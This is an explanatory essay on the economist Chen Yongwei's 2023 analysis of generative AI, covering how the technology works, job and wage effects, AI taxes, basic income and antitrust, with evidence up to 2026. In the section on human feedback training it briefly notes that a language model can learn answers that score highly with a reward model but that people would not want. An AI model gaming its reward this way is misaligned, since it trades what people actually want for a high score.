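# Chen Yongwei on the economics, regulation and safety of AI

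## Chen Yongwei's work and his 2023 account of generative AI

Chen Yongwei (陈永伟) is a Chinese economist who studies artificial intelligence and digital markets. He heads the research department of *Comparative Studies* (《比较》), an economics journal in Beijing, and writes a column for the *Economic Observer* (经济观察报), a business newspaper. Since 2023 much of his work has dealt with generative AI, which produces new content such as text, images and code. He has written about how it works, whose jobs it threatens, how much market power its makers hold and what governments should do about the technology. He has also explained Western disputes over AI safety to Chinese readers. He laid the groundwork for most of this in *超越 ChatGPT* (陈, 2023), or "Beyond ChatGPT", a seventeen-page article in the *Journal of Shandong University*.

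### Research before ChatGPT

Chen had by then been publishing on AI for five years. In 2018 he surveyed the recent literature on AI and economics and, with Xu Duo (许多), wrote an article for *Comparative Studies* on AI's effect on employment. In 2022 he published three papers on the digital economy. One was on killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a young one to keep it from becoming a competitor. Another, written with Cheng Hua (程华), compared the economy of the metaverse, a shared virtual world, with the real economy. The third was on Web 3.0, a proposed version of the internet in which users would own their data and digital assets.

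"Beyond ChatGPT" draws on all of this. Chen repeats the point from his Web 3.0 paper that internet users who make content for one another produce too little good content, because their skills and incentives are limited. He argues that generative AI can fill that gap. He also sees a likely use for it in the metaverse, which he wrote about earlier, because a virtual world needs huge numbers of varied 3D figures and objects that would be very expensive for human designers to make.

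Chen's journal had also printed a more sceptical view of AI. Xu Chenggang (许, 2018), in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("Artificial Intelligence, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions"), answered Chinese commentators who hoped that big data and AI might revive central planning. Xu argued that data come from markets, so a state that abolished markets would lose the data along with the incentive to innovate. Xu added that nobody can measure or transmit some kinds of information, and that machines cannot learn some kinds of recognition. Chen shares Xu's trust in competition but is much less sure about the limits of AI, and credits ChatGPT with creativity and even a degree of social intelligence.

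### From prediction to generation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Chen was consulting his web sources on 27 February 2023, so the article is an early account of the technology. He wrote it for economists and starts from a term they already used, "prediction machine", which Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb had applied to AI in a 2018 book. Chen calls this older kind analytical AI. It extracts information from data and forecasts trends, and a person then decides what to do. It could finish few tasks alone. Generative AI also predicts, but in Chen's account it then makes a judgement and delivers a finished product, so he expects its economic effects to be far larger.

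Underneath, he explains, every generative method models how the training examples are distributed and then draws new samples from that model. The contrast is easy to put in symbols. An analytical system typically estimates p(y | x), such as the probability y that a borrower with record x will default. A generative system estimates p(x), the distribution of the examples themselves. ChatGPT belongs to the autoregressive family, which breaks a text into a chain:

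p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a prediction of the next word from the words before it. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Because this kind of generation is repeated prediction, Chen's distinction between the two sorts of AI is less sharp than he makes it. His own list of generative products includes DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which he says is used to predict protein structures. The distinction holds up better as one about work, between systems that give a person a forecast and systems that produce what the person was going to make.

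Chen describes four families of model besides the autoregressive one, and none is best overall in his comparison. Generative adversarial networks are fast and produce good images, but their output lacks variety and their training is unstable. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise back into a picture step by step, do well on quality, variety and stability but are slow to generate. Variational autoencoders and flow models give up quality for other advantages. This is partly why he later warns officials against backing a single technical route.

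### Algorithms, computing power and data

Chen attributes the boom to joint progress in algorithms, computing power and data, and calls algorithms the most critical of these. His main example is the transformer, a network design that a Google team published in 2017. Earlier language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another. They were slow because the steps could not run in parallel, and they lost earlier information over a long passage. The transformer instead uses self-attention, which calculates how much each word bears on every other. Chen illustrates this with the English word "bank". If "river" appears nearby, the system is more likely to interpret "bank" as the side of a river than as a financial institution.

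In the usual formulation, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word, a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j depends on the product qᵢ·kⱼ, and the new representation of word i is the weighted average of all the values. The machine can compute the weights together because none has to be computed before another. Chen concludes that the length of the input no longer matters, which is too strong. The transformer made long texts possible, but a text of n words needs about n² weights, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the work.

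His history of OpenAI's models also fits poorly with the ranking of causes. He writes that GPT-2 hardly differed from GPT-1 in principle, and that GPT-3 brought no great change of principle either. GPT-3 had far more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, 175 billion in this case) and far more training data, and it performed much better. By this account, the improvement between 2018 and 2020 came from scale. One can defend the ranking by saying that the transformer made scale usable, which is probably what Chen means. But then the causes are complements, and the question of which mattered most has no clear answer.

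### The human feedback step

GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it rambled and sometimes produced offensive remarks, which made it hard for OpenAI to sell. The remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that a second model, fitted to human ratings, scores highly. Chen describes most of the procedure correctly. People label a sample of training material and score the model's outputs. Researchers use the scores to build the second model, called the reward model, which estimates what people prefer. In the last step, he writes, the reward model and the original model go through "adversarial" reinforcement training (对抗强化训练), which keeps correcting improper outputs.

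"Adversarial" is the wrong word, and his own account of generative adversarial networks, three pages earlier, shows why. There, a generator makes fake samples and a discriminator tries to detect them. Their aims conflict, and each improves against the other. The method in the paper Chen cites, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), contains no such contest. Labellers write sample answers, which the language model learns to imitate, and then rank several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers fit a reward model r to the rankings. Finally they adjust the language model π to make this quantity as large as possible:

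average of r(prompt, answer) − β · (distance of π from the model it started as)

The second term stops the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The language model is trained to raise the score, and the reward model isn't trained to lower it.

The distinction matters because a discriminator gets stricter as the generator improves, whereas a reward model is only as good as the ratings behind it. With enough training, a language model can produce answers that score highly but that people would not prefer. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the procedure yields a model in line with human preferences and values. It captures only the preferences of the labellers a company hired, to the extent that the reward model could learn them.

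### Three channels in production

Chen expects AI to give consumers more, better and more varied goods, and more leisure as it takes over tedious paperwork. His account of the production side is more original. He argues that AI affects production in three ways: by speeding up automation, by recombining knowledge into new ideas, and by creating new inputs, above all synthetic data.

Chen, himself an economist, argues that the early economic literature confused AI with automation, since analytical AI usually helped with only a small part of a job. Generative AI differs because it can carry out several steps of a process and deliver a result without a human decision in between. One of his examples is industrial design, where a designer traditionally moves from idea to prototype to detail to testing, and a fault found in testing can mean scrapping a whole batch. Software that proposes and revises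 designs early on shortens this process and reduces waste. Chen also disagreed with the standard forecast of whose work would disappear.

The idea of recombination comes from growth theory, in the line of Paul Romer and Charles Jones, and Chen thinks economists of AI had neglected it. New knowledge often combines existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as ideas accumulate. A thousand ideas give 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Hardly any are useful, so the scarce resource is the ability to search through them. Chen's examples are all searches of this kind. Chip designers face billions of ways to lay out components on a wafer. Materials scientists can now start from the property they want and look for a structure that has it. A team led from a Max Planck institute in Germany used machine learning to find several new alloys. The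 company Insilico Medicine took 21 days to develop a candidate compound against fibrosis.

Synthetic data is the channel for which Chen gives cost figures. Machine learning needs labelled examples, and real ones are expensive to collect, uneven in quality and often private. Chen reports that labelling an image by hand costs 6 dollars, compared with 6 cents using synthetic data. At those rates, a training set of 100,000 images would cost 6,000 dollars instead of 600,000.

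The figure is an estimate by AI.Reverie, a company that sold synthetic data. Chen took it from an NVIDIA blog post of June 2021, which predates the boom he uses it to explain. The figure is also a cost per image, so it leaves out the cost of building a generator. A buyer who spends, say, 100,000 dollars on building one saves 5.94 dollars per image and breaks even after about 16,800 images. Synthetic data is therefore still cheaper for large projects, but not for small ones.

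Chen also writes that models often learn better from synthetic data than from real data, but his evidence is a single study by MIT, Boston University and IBM on recognising human actions. He further claims that synthetic data avoids privacy problems because a machine made it. Later in the same article, he cites research in which people recovered original training data from a generative model, which weakens that claim.

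### A general-purpose technology

The title of Chen's second 2023 paper plays on two meanings of GPT, which is both the name of OpenAI's models and economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology, such as electricity. The paper argues that generative AI meets the three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads through the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The concept goes back to a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which "Beyond ChatGPT" also cites.

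In early 2023, improvement was the easiest test for generative AI to pass, because GPT-3 was so far ahead of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Chen's evidence for further inventions was the alloys, the chips and the drug candidates. These were real results, but most came from laboratories, and several came from systems quite unlike ChatGPT. Spread through the economy was largely a forecast. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in under two months, but trying a chatbot is different from reorganising a factory around it, and reorganising factories around electricity took decades.

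The label has since become widely accepted. ShanghaiTech's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026), a policy note on AI and economics, takes it as given that AI is a general-purpose technology and discusses the consequences. It contrasts the view of Anton Korinek and others, who think self-improving AI could bring explosive growth, with Jones's "weak links" model, in which physical bottlenecks hold growth back.

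Chen's figures on medicines illustrate the second position, though he does not use them that way. He reports that American drug companies spent an average of 1.08 billion dollars to bring a new drug to market in 2010, a third of it on the research stage. If AI made that stage free, a company would save 360 million dollars but still spend 720 million. Insilico's 21-day result is impressive, but it shortens only one stage of drug development. A technology that passes the three tests will matter in many places, but economists cannot infer from this how fast output will grow, and Chen's 2023 account offers no estimate.

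### What happened to costs

In 2023, Chen is concerned with the cost of training. He notes that Microsoft assembled a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors for GPT-3, and that training it took as much computing as a machine running at a quadrillion operations a second would do in 3,640 days, or almost ten years. Few companies other than the giants can pay for this, which is why he worries about competition.

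The price of using a finished model is a different quantity, and it collapsed. On 21 May 2024, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, Alibaba Cloud cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. That undercut the 0.8 yuan that ByteDance had set six days before. Four hours later Baidu made two of its models free. Cuts this close together seem to reflect competition for customers more than falling costs, although KrASIA attributes the gentler reductions of 2023 to more efficient training and economies of scale. Prices kept falling, and in the summer of 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a coding model that costs pennies for large amounts of code, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

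AI has become cheaper to use, but the industry is still expensive to run. Axios compares the falling prices with the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are putting into computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives a reason to expect both, arguing that better algorithms will raise spending on computing power, even as a share of GDP. After DeepSeek trained strong models with modest resources, many commentators predicted, by contrast, that demand for advanced chips would fall.

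At Alibaba's new price, a fortieth of the old one, customers spend more in total once they use more than forty times as much. If Epoch is right, better algorithms make each chip worth more, and the three causes Chen listed in 2023 reinforce one another. His remark that algorithms were the critical cause would then be a poor guide to where the money is spent.

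## Jobs and income: his 2023 forecast and later evidence

In his forecast about jobs, Chen partly corrected his own earlier view. In "Beyond ChatGPT" he lists his 2018 article with Xu Duo among the many studies that expected less educated workers to lose most. By 2023 he thought generative AI had changed this pattern and put well-paid office staff at greater risk.

### Why he changed the forecast

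The older view rests on the routine-task framework, which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003. They argued that computers take over routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. Adding up invoices is routine, but persuading a client or cleaning a cluttered room is not, because nobody can spell out every step in advance. In Chen's summary, people with little education do most of the routine work, so automation hurts them most. That summary is too simple, because bookkeepers and clerks also do routine work and earn more than cleaners. Economists who used the framework often found that computers had reduced middle-wage work but spared many low-wage jobs.

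Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford extended the framework in 2013 to cover machine learning, which can learn a task from examples without written rules. They identified three areas where machines still did badly: social intelligence, creativity, and perceiving and handling physical objects. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to those labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 American occupations could be automated. Occupations with more educated workers tended to get lower probabilities.

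Chen reports that 47% of these occupations could suffer a severe impact within twenty years. Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. A share of occupations can differ widely from a share of employment, because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand.

Chen's case for the reversal follows from the list of weaknesses. He argues that ChatGPT is creative and converses with some social skill, so two of the barriers that protected educated workers have weakened. He doesn't say so, but the barrier around physical work has not weakened. He cites other economists who had reached similar conclusions that winter, including Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In later research, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, writing for the Kellogg School of Management, conclude that new technologies historically displaced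 more physical work and that AI is reversing the trend.

### Testing his evidence

Chen's first piece of evidence is a *Business Insider* article from February 2023, for which journalists asked experts which jobs generative AI was most likely to replace. He sets the ten answers beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities:

| Job on the *Business Insider* list | Frey and Osborne's probability, as Chen gives it |
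|---|---|
| Technology workers (he uses industrial engineers) | 1.1% |
| Media workers (he uses multimedia producers) | 1.5% |
| Legal workers | 3.5% |
| Market research analysts | 61% |
| Teachers (he uses primary school teachers) | 0.44% |
| Finance staff | 1.6% |
| Traders | no figure |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Accountants | 94% |
| Customer service staff | 55% |

Chen writes that, apart from customer service and a few others, these are skilled, well-paid jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated very unlikely to disappear. His table gives figures for nine of the jobs, and six of those figures support his claim. The figures for market research analysts and accountants contradict it, and Frey and Osborne placed accountants among the workers most at risk in the economy.

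The substitutions also make his case look stronger. *Business Insider*'s examples of technology workers included coders and computer programmers, and Frey and Osborne put programmers at 48%, far above their figure for industrial engineers. Its legal examples were paralegals and legal assistants, whom Frey and Osborne put at 94%. The 3.5% in Chen's table is their figure for lawyers. The clearest remaining reversals are for teachers, designers and media workers. Even for these jobs, the table compares a model's estimates with the opinions of a few experts, so it shows a change in expert opinion and does not measure changes in employment.

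His second source, Ali Zarifhonarvar's *Economics of ChatGPT* (2023), is more systematic. Zarifhonarvar used the job descriptions in the International Standard Classification of Occupations to judge how far ChatGPT would affect each category. He rated 95 of the 126 professional categories as fully affected, 9 as partly affected and 22 as unaffected. Of the 51 elementary categories, such as cleaning and labouring, he rated none as fully affected, 35 as partly affected and 16 as unaffected.

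The shares differ sharply for full effects, at 75% against zero, but are much closer, at 83% and 69%, if partial effects count too. The shares are based on counts of categories, so a rare profession weighs as much as a common one. Under the routine-task framework, computers were never expected to replace cleaners, so the new finding is the exposure of professionals.

Being affected is also different from being replaced. Suppose AI lets a translator finish twice as many pages a day. If customers buy the same amount of translation, employers need half as many translators. If translation gets cheaper and customers buy three times as much, employers need 50% more translators than before. Yicai's *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？* (2026) ("Is AI Taking Jobs or Making Them?") describes a paper by two Chinese scholars, Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo, that distinguishes the substitution effect, which removes work, from higher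 productivity, larger markets and new occupations, which restore it. Zarifhonarvar's categories don't cover the forces that restore work, and Chen goes from "affected" to a warning about graduate unemployment without estimating them.

Jobs could also survive while their pay falls. In February 2023 Frey compared ChatGPT with Uber's effect on taxis, according to Fortune's *The economist who predicted that A.I. would replace half…* (2023). Uber's software let people without a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets do the same work, and the extra competition lowered drivers' earnings. A chatbot that helps weak writers produce decent copy could lower copywriters' earnings in the same way. Chen doesn't mention this case when he discusses unemployment, but it fits well with his account of wages.

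### Wages and the return to capital

Chen describes two ways generative AI can increase inequality. One is through the labour market, where pay falls in occupations whose work AI can do and rises in those that complement AI, such as AI engineering and prompt writing. He does not estimate the total effect, but expects far more people to lose than gain in the short run.

The other route is through ownership of capital. Generative AI needs a great deal of capital, so it may raise the return to capital, above all for the leading companies, and some of that profit would come from market power. As evidence, he cites the rise in OpenAI's valuation from 14 billion dollars in 2021 to 29 billion in early 2023, and the 80 billion dollars Microsoft gained in market value on the day it announced ChatGPT's addition to Bing and Edge. Both increases reflect what investors expected to earn, and could be reversed.

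If Chen is right about who loses, the two routes have partly opposite effects on inequality. For example, if AI cuts an office worker's monthly pay from 12,000 yuan to 9,000 while a cleaner still earns 4,000, the ratio of their wages falls from 3 to 2.25, and wages become more equal. But if the lost 3,000 yuan goes to shareholders, overall income may become less equal. Chen says only that inequality may become more complicated.

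Employers may also use AI to hold wages down without replacing anyone. Yang's *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* reports that Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, warned in Beijing that "algorithmic collusion" could quietly erode pay. Ernst considered this a greater danger than a "robot apocalypse".

### The labour market by late 2026

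The American data support Chen Yongwei on which occupations would be affected, but they point to a different age group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Chen Yongwei had worried most about older staff. He wrote that many jobs at risk take long experience, and that the people who hold them are often older and know little outside their own field. So far, experience seems to have protected people, probably because junior staff do more of the work that someone has already written down, which is what language models learn from.

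*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. These findings are compatible because a drop in hiring reduces headcount slowly. If a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces 80 leavers a year and now replaces only 60, it shrinks by 2% in a year, but applicants face a quarter fewer openings.

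Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy alone could explain this, since employers in most industries hire fewer beginners when business is slow. The American and French comparisons are better evidence for AI's role because they contrast exposed work with other work, though exposed industries may have slowed for other reasons.

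There is less evidence for China. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in October 2026 that AI's effect on jobs was not yet visible in macroeconomic data, although some recruitment figures showed early signs of it. Yicai's *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显* (2026) ("Cai Fang: AI's Impact on Jobs Is Not Yet Obvious") also reports the view that AI devalues young workers' entry-level skills, which is consistent with the American findings.

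In November Cai (2026), in *防止出现人工智能的"经济奇点"* ("Preventing an AI 'Economic Singularity'"), proposed an indirect measure of job destruction:

jobs destroyed = new urban jobs − net increase in urban employment

If cities added 12 million new jobs in a year but urban employment rose by only 4 million, the measure would put job destruction at 8 million. Cai finds that job creation has been fairly stable for more than ten years while destruction has grown. But the measure includes losses from any cause, and the trend began well before ChatGPT. Cai attributes it to industrial restructuring and automation generally. Ernst attributes youth unemployment mostly to the economic slowdown.

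Chinese writers also disagree about who is most at risk. An opinion article in Caixin (2026) predicts, as Chen did, that knowledge-intensive office workers will bear the earliest losses. Lu and Gui (2025), in *Impact analysis of artificial intelligence technology on employment and income in China*, warn that vulnerable groups will find it harder to get work. Both could be right, because graduates who cannot find office jobs may compete for less skilled ones, which would shift some of the loss to people whose own tasks AI cannot do.

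Chen also reassures readers that every technological revolution has created enough new jobs to keep employment roughly in balance, and he sees the difficulty as matching people to those jobs. Cai accepts that new jobs come eventually but stresses the delay. An example is the "Engels' pause" during the first Industrial Revolution, when British output grew while workers' wages stagnated. The pause looks brief in long-run data, but it lasted for much of many people's working lives. In QQ's *AI and Jobs* (2026), economists at Singapore Management University also ask whether job losses will come before AI has created enough jobs and wealth.

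### Services, flexible work and training

Chen's first remedy is to expand services. He argues that AI will give people more wealth and leisure, and that they will want more services, especially ones with emotional value, which AI is least able to replace. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast. He had just cited ChatGPT's social intelligence as a reason office workers were in danger, and customer service is on the *Business Insider* list. He could answer that people will pay for human company because it is human, but that would cover only some service jobs.

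Cai also favours services, but for a different reason. Yicai reports that he wants industries where demand can grow strongly and productivity is low, because they need many workers. Low productivity usually means low pay, so Cai would partly separate workers' incomes from their individual productivity. Chen does not say what his service jobs would pay.

He next recommends support for the sharing economy and gig work, since people may work shorter hours and change jobs more often. A former vice-minister of human resources, quoted by Yicai, put the number of people in China working in delivery, ride-hailing, domestic and similar services at 85 million in 2025. Zhang (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?*, describes jobs becoming more informal and fragmented. Cai points out that China built its labour protections and social insurance around the employer. A courier who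 works through several apps may not have an employer, so promoting gig work before changing those rules would move people out of the system at the time they began to need it.

Chen's case for lifelong training is easier to accept, and official policy has moved in the same direction. In October 2026 the State Council's General Office announced AI training for groups including graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. Caixin's *密切关注AI对就业结构的影响* (2026) ("Closely Watching AI's Effect on the Structure of Employment") reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission called for close attention to that effect at a press conference on 3 November.

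To pay for training, Chen suggests a loan secured on future wages, an idea he takes from the American computer scientist Jerry Kaplan. An employer would indicate that it intends to hire the trainee, and the government would subsidise employers or cut their taxes according to how many trainees they hired. But repayment could take too long. A worker who borrows 60,000 yuan and repays a tenth of a 6,000-yuan monthly wage would need 100 months, or more than eight years, even without interest. Chen expects jobs to change faster than that, so the new skill could be obsolete before the worker has paid for it. Older workers, whom he most wants to help, also have the fewest years left to repay.

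### The tax and the basic income

Chen writes that some people will not find work whatever they do, and that the state should support them with money from a tax on companies that develop AI or use it on a large scale. A company that hired people instead would pay less, depending on how many jobs it provided. Bill Gates had made a similar proposal for robots in 2017. Huanqiu reports that O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for such a tax because the United States relies heavily on income tax, so mass unemployment would cut revenue just as welfare spending rose.

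Chen discusses no objections to the tax, including the obvious and serious one that nobody can say clearly what it should cover. An American venture capitalist quoted by Huanqiu asks whether the power loom was a robot or a tool, and whether governments should have taxed tractors. The same critic describes software that once took 20 engineers and now takes three because of open-source code, which the state should also tax by the same logic.

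Chen's discount for hiring would help a little, because officials can count employees more easily than they can define AI. But it would favor large employers. A new company with five staff that relies on AI from the start would get almost no discount, although it has dismissed nobody. A large employer could cut a thousand jobs and still claim the discount for those that remained. Linking the discount to changes in employment would solve the second problem but not the first. The tax would also discourage the use of AI, which Chen expects to create the wealth to fund his other remedies.

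Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas later made a better argument for a tax in "The AI Layoff Trap". They argue for a Pigouvian tax on automation, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a company 40, but the worker's lost spending costs ten equal companies 60 in total. The company that replaces the worker bears only 6 of that loss, so it gains 34. If all ten do the same, each saves 40 but loses 60. A tax of 54, equal to the harm to the other nine, would make the first company keep the worker.

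Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that basic income and retraining cannot solve this problem. Scott, who campaigns for a basic income, calls their core idea good but rejects what they say about basic income. Chen's tax is meant to raise money, whereas Falk and Tsoukalas's is meant to stop companies from replacing workers. If their tax succeeded, it would raise very little for the people already out of work.

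If AI creates enough wealth, Chen adds, China could study using the tax to fund a basic income for everyone. He gives no amount, but 1,000 yuan a month for 1.4 billion people would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, about three-quarters of the roughly 22 trillion that China's governments collected in general budget revenue in 2024. The AI industry would have to be enormous to pay for that. Some people in the industry expect change on this scale. Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that a DeepSeek spokesperson said in November 2025 that replacing the vast majority of human jobs would mark the AI revolution's success.

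Cai's June 2026 proposals start with smaller steps, including pensions for all older people regardless of contributions and a move from minimum wages towards living wages, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*. Cai also raises the possibility of broader income support that borrows from basic income. A pension for all older people would reach the older workers Chen worries about without requiring them to prove that AI took their jobs.

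## Competition, industrial policy and regulation from 2023 to 2026

The profits Chen wanted to tax would come partly from market power. In "Beyond ChatGPT" he expects generative AI to strengthen the large technology companies, which are adding it to businesses where they already lead. His evidence is a table of twenty well-known products. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind made nine, OpenAI five, and Facebook and Microsoft two each. Only the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came from smaller independent companies. The table has no sales figures or market shares, and it supports his point best if OpenAI counts as an ally of Microsoft.

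### Training costs and contestable markets

Chen observes that no law keeps companies out of this market and that anyone can read about the transformer and the main training methods. Few companies enter, however, because hardly any besides the giants can afford to train a large model. He uses this to criticise a common reading of contestable-market theory, which the American economist William Baumol presented in a 1982 article. In a contestable market, firms can enter and leave so cheaply that the threat of entry forces even a single seller to keep its prices low. Chen writes that some later scholars considered a market contestable as long as it had no legal or administrative barriers, but he argues that cost can also be a barrier.

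Baumol's conditions allow for a high cost of entry. He required that newcomers have access to the same techniques as established firms, and that they be able to leave without losing what they spent on entering. An airline that buys an aircraft for $100 million, tries a new route and then sells the aircraft for $95 million has lost only $5 million on it. The $5 million it can't recover is a sunk cost, and sunk costs are what protect established firms. Chen treats an AI company's spending on processors and on computing as one high cost, but the company can resell the processors, while the money it spent on months of computing for a model that found no customers is sunk.

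The theory also needs established firms to react slowly. Entry pays only if

(price − running cost) × daily sales × days before rivals cut prices > sunk cost

Suppose a newcomer spends 40 million yuan on training, earns 0.2 yuan on every million tokens and sells a trillion tokens a day. It makes 200,000 yuan a day and needs 200 days to recover its training costs. By comparison, Baidu responded to Alibaba's price cut in May 2024 within four hours.

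### DeepSeek's entry

DeepSeek seemed to refute Chen in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1. Its parent company claimed that training cost only 6 million dollars (Fortune, 2026). According to Caixin's *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025), DeepSeek said R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks at 2 to 4 percent of the price. Wu Yanjun (武, 2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* ("Thoughts on AI Innovation and Open Source Development"), concludes that cheap training has lowered the barrier to developing and using AI.

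In its technical report on V3, the model on which R1 is built, DeepSeek reached the figure of roughly 6 million dollars by multiplying 2.788 million hours of processor time by an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, which gives 5.576 million dollars. This excludes earlier research, trial runs and the price of the cluster, which had 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At, say, 30,000 dollars each, the chips would cost about 61 million dollars.

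DeepSeek also had an unusual owner, the quantitative investment fund High-Flyer, which named its new AI company in May 2023. Yu Lili wrote in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) that many start-ups were then changing direction or retreating because large companies had entered the field. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek shows that companies other than technology giants can enter, but it is weak evidence that entry is cheap, because its owner had as many processors as Microsoft assembled for GPT-3, and newer ones.

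Companies that start from somebody else's model face much lower costs. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Angelica Ang (2025) reports in Fortune China that Airbnb has adopted Alibaba's open model Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb did not have to train a large model itself. Chen's barrier therefore applies mainly to the makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. It matters less for the companies building those products, although Airbnb's supplier is still a giant.

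Cheap training does not bring customers. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI战略重大转变* ("A Major Change in OpenAI's Strategy") that less than three months after R1 appeared, OpenAI closed a 40 billion dollar funding round and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 400 million to 500 million in a month. A newcomer with an equally good model would still have to persuade those people to switch.

Researchers disagree about whether data are also a barrier to entry. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can find training data in open sources or buy them. Wang Lei (2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管* ("Monopoly Risks of Generative AI and Their Cooperative Regulation"), argues that large companies keep others out by controlling data and computing power. Chen mentions only the cost of training when he discusses entry, but his advice on copyright could make data expensive.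 He wants the law to specify when training on other people's work is fair use and when it infringes their rights. If a large news archive cost 50 million dollars to license, a newcomer would pay about nine times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

### Partnerships without control

Chen's second point about competition draws on his earlier research on killer acquisitions. Regulators now watch these purchases closely, and Chen thinks this is why Microsoft and Google have turned to partnerships with smaller, innovative companies. Microsoft works with OpenAI without a controlling stake, which in his view makes it easier to avoid merger review and lets Microsoft keep its distance from OpenAI's risks. He expected competition authorities to have trouble classifying such arrangements.

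Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. British merger law recognises three degrees of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control and a controlling interest. Moving from one degree to a higher one can count as a new merger. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019 but had not gained de facto control since. It therefore had no new merger to review, and the usual four-month period for reviewing the 2019 deal had long since ended. The CMA warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

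But an unusual deal structure does not always avoid review. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA reviewed the deal as a merger and cleared it that September.

The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had obtained shares of revenue, some consultation or control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. If a cloud company invests 1 billion dollars and receives 600 million back in cloud fees, its net cost is 400 million plus the cost of providing the service. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give investors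 sensitive information about the developers. They did not decide whether any partnership broke the law.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, defends the partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which platforms provide money and computing power and developers make models. Chen's argument about costs supports this view. If only giant companies can pay for training, a small laboratory needs their money to compete, and blocking the partnership would leave one fewer competitor. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, discuss the danger that a company with power in one layer of the industry will extend it to others. An authority could deal with much of this danger by prohibiting exclusive supply while allowing the investment. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing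 capacity but kept a right of first refusal.

The same pattern exists in China. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, in its financial year to March 2024. China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies when a company gains control or decisive influence over another, whether by contract or by buying shares. Chinese officials could therefore examine many such partnerships under existing law.

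### Existing law and new law

Chen relies on that flexibility in his antitrust advice. He accepts that generative AI has some unusual features, including very high entry costs and partnerships with start-ups, but says the existing framework can handle them for now. He asks whether Microsoft's bundling of ChatGPT with its Azure cloud counts as tying, and whether Google favours its own product by connecting its chatbot Bard to search. He sees both as ordinary questions about platforms. He advises authorities to learn from individual cases and then publish guidelines and judicial interpretations, without amending the law.

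Waiting also made practical sense because China's revised Anti-Monopoly Law had taken effect only in August 2022, half a year before he wrote. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says that regulators have since added detailed rules and guidelines, but that parts of the law still leave much room for interpretation.

Learning from cases is slow, though. The CMA needed fifteen months to establish that it could not review Microsoft's partnership. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* ("A Framework for Governing Competition in General-Purpose Large Models"), Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025) would also use existing tools but add rules that apply before any harm occurs. Wang doubts that antitrust agencies can keep up alone and wants large companies to regulate themselves under the agencies' supervision. The companies that control data and computing power would then help decide who else gets them.

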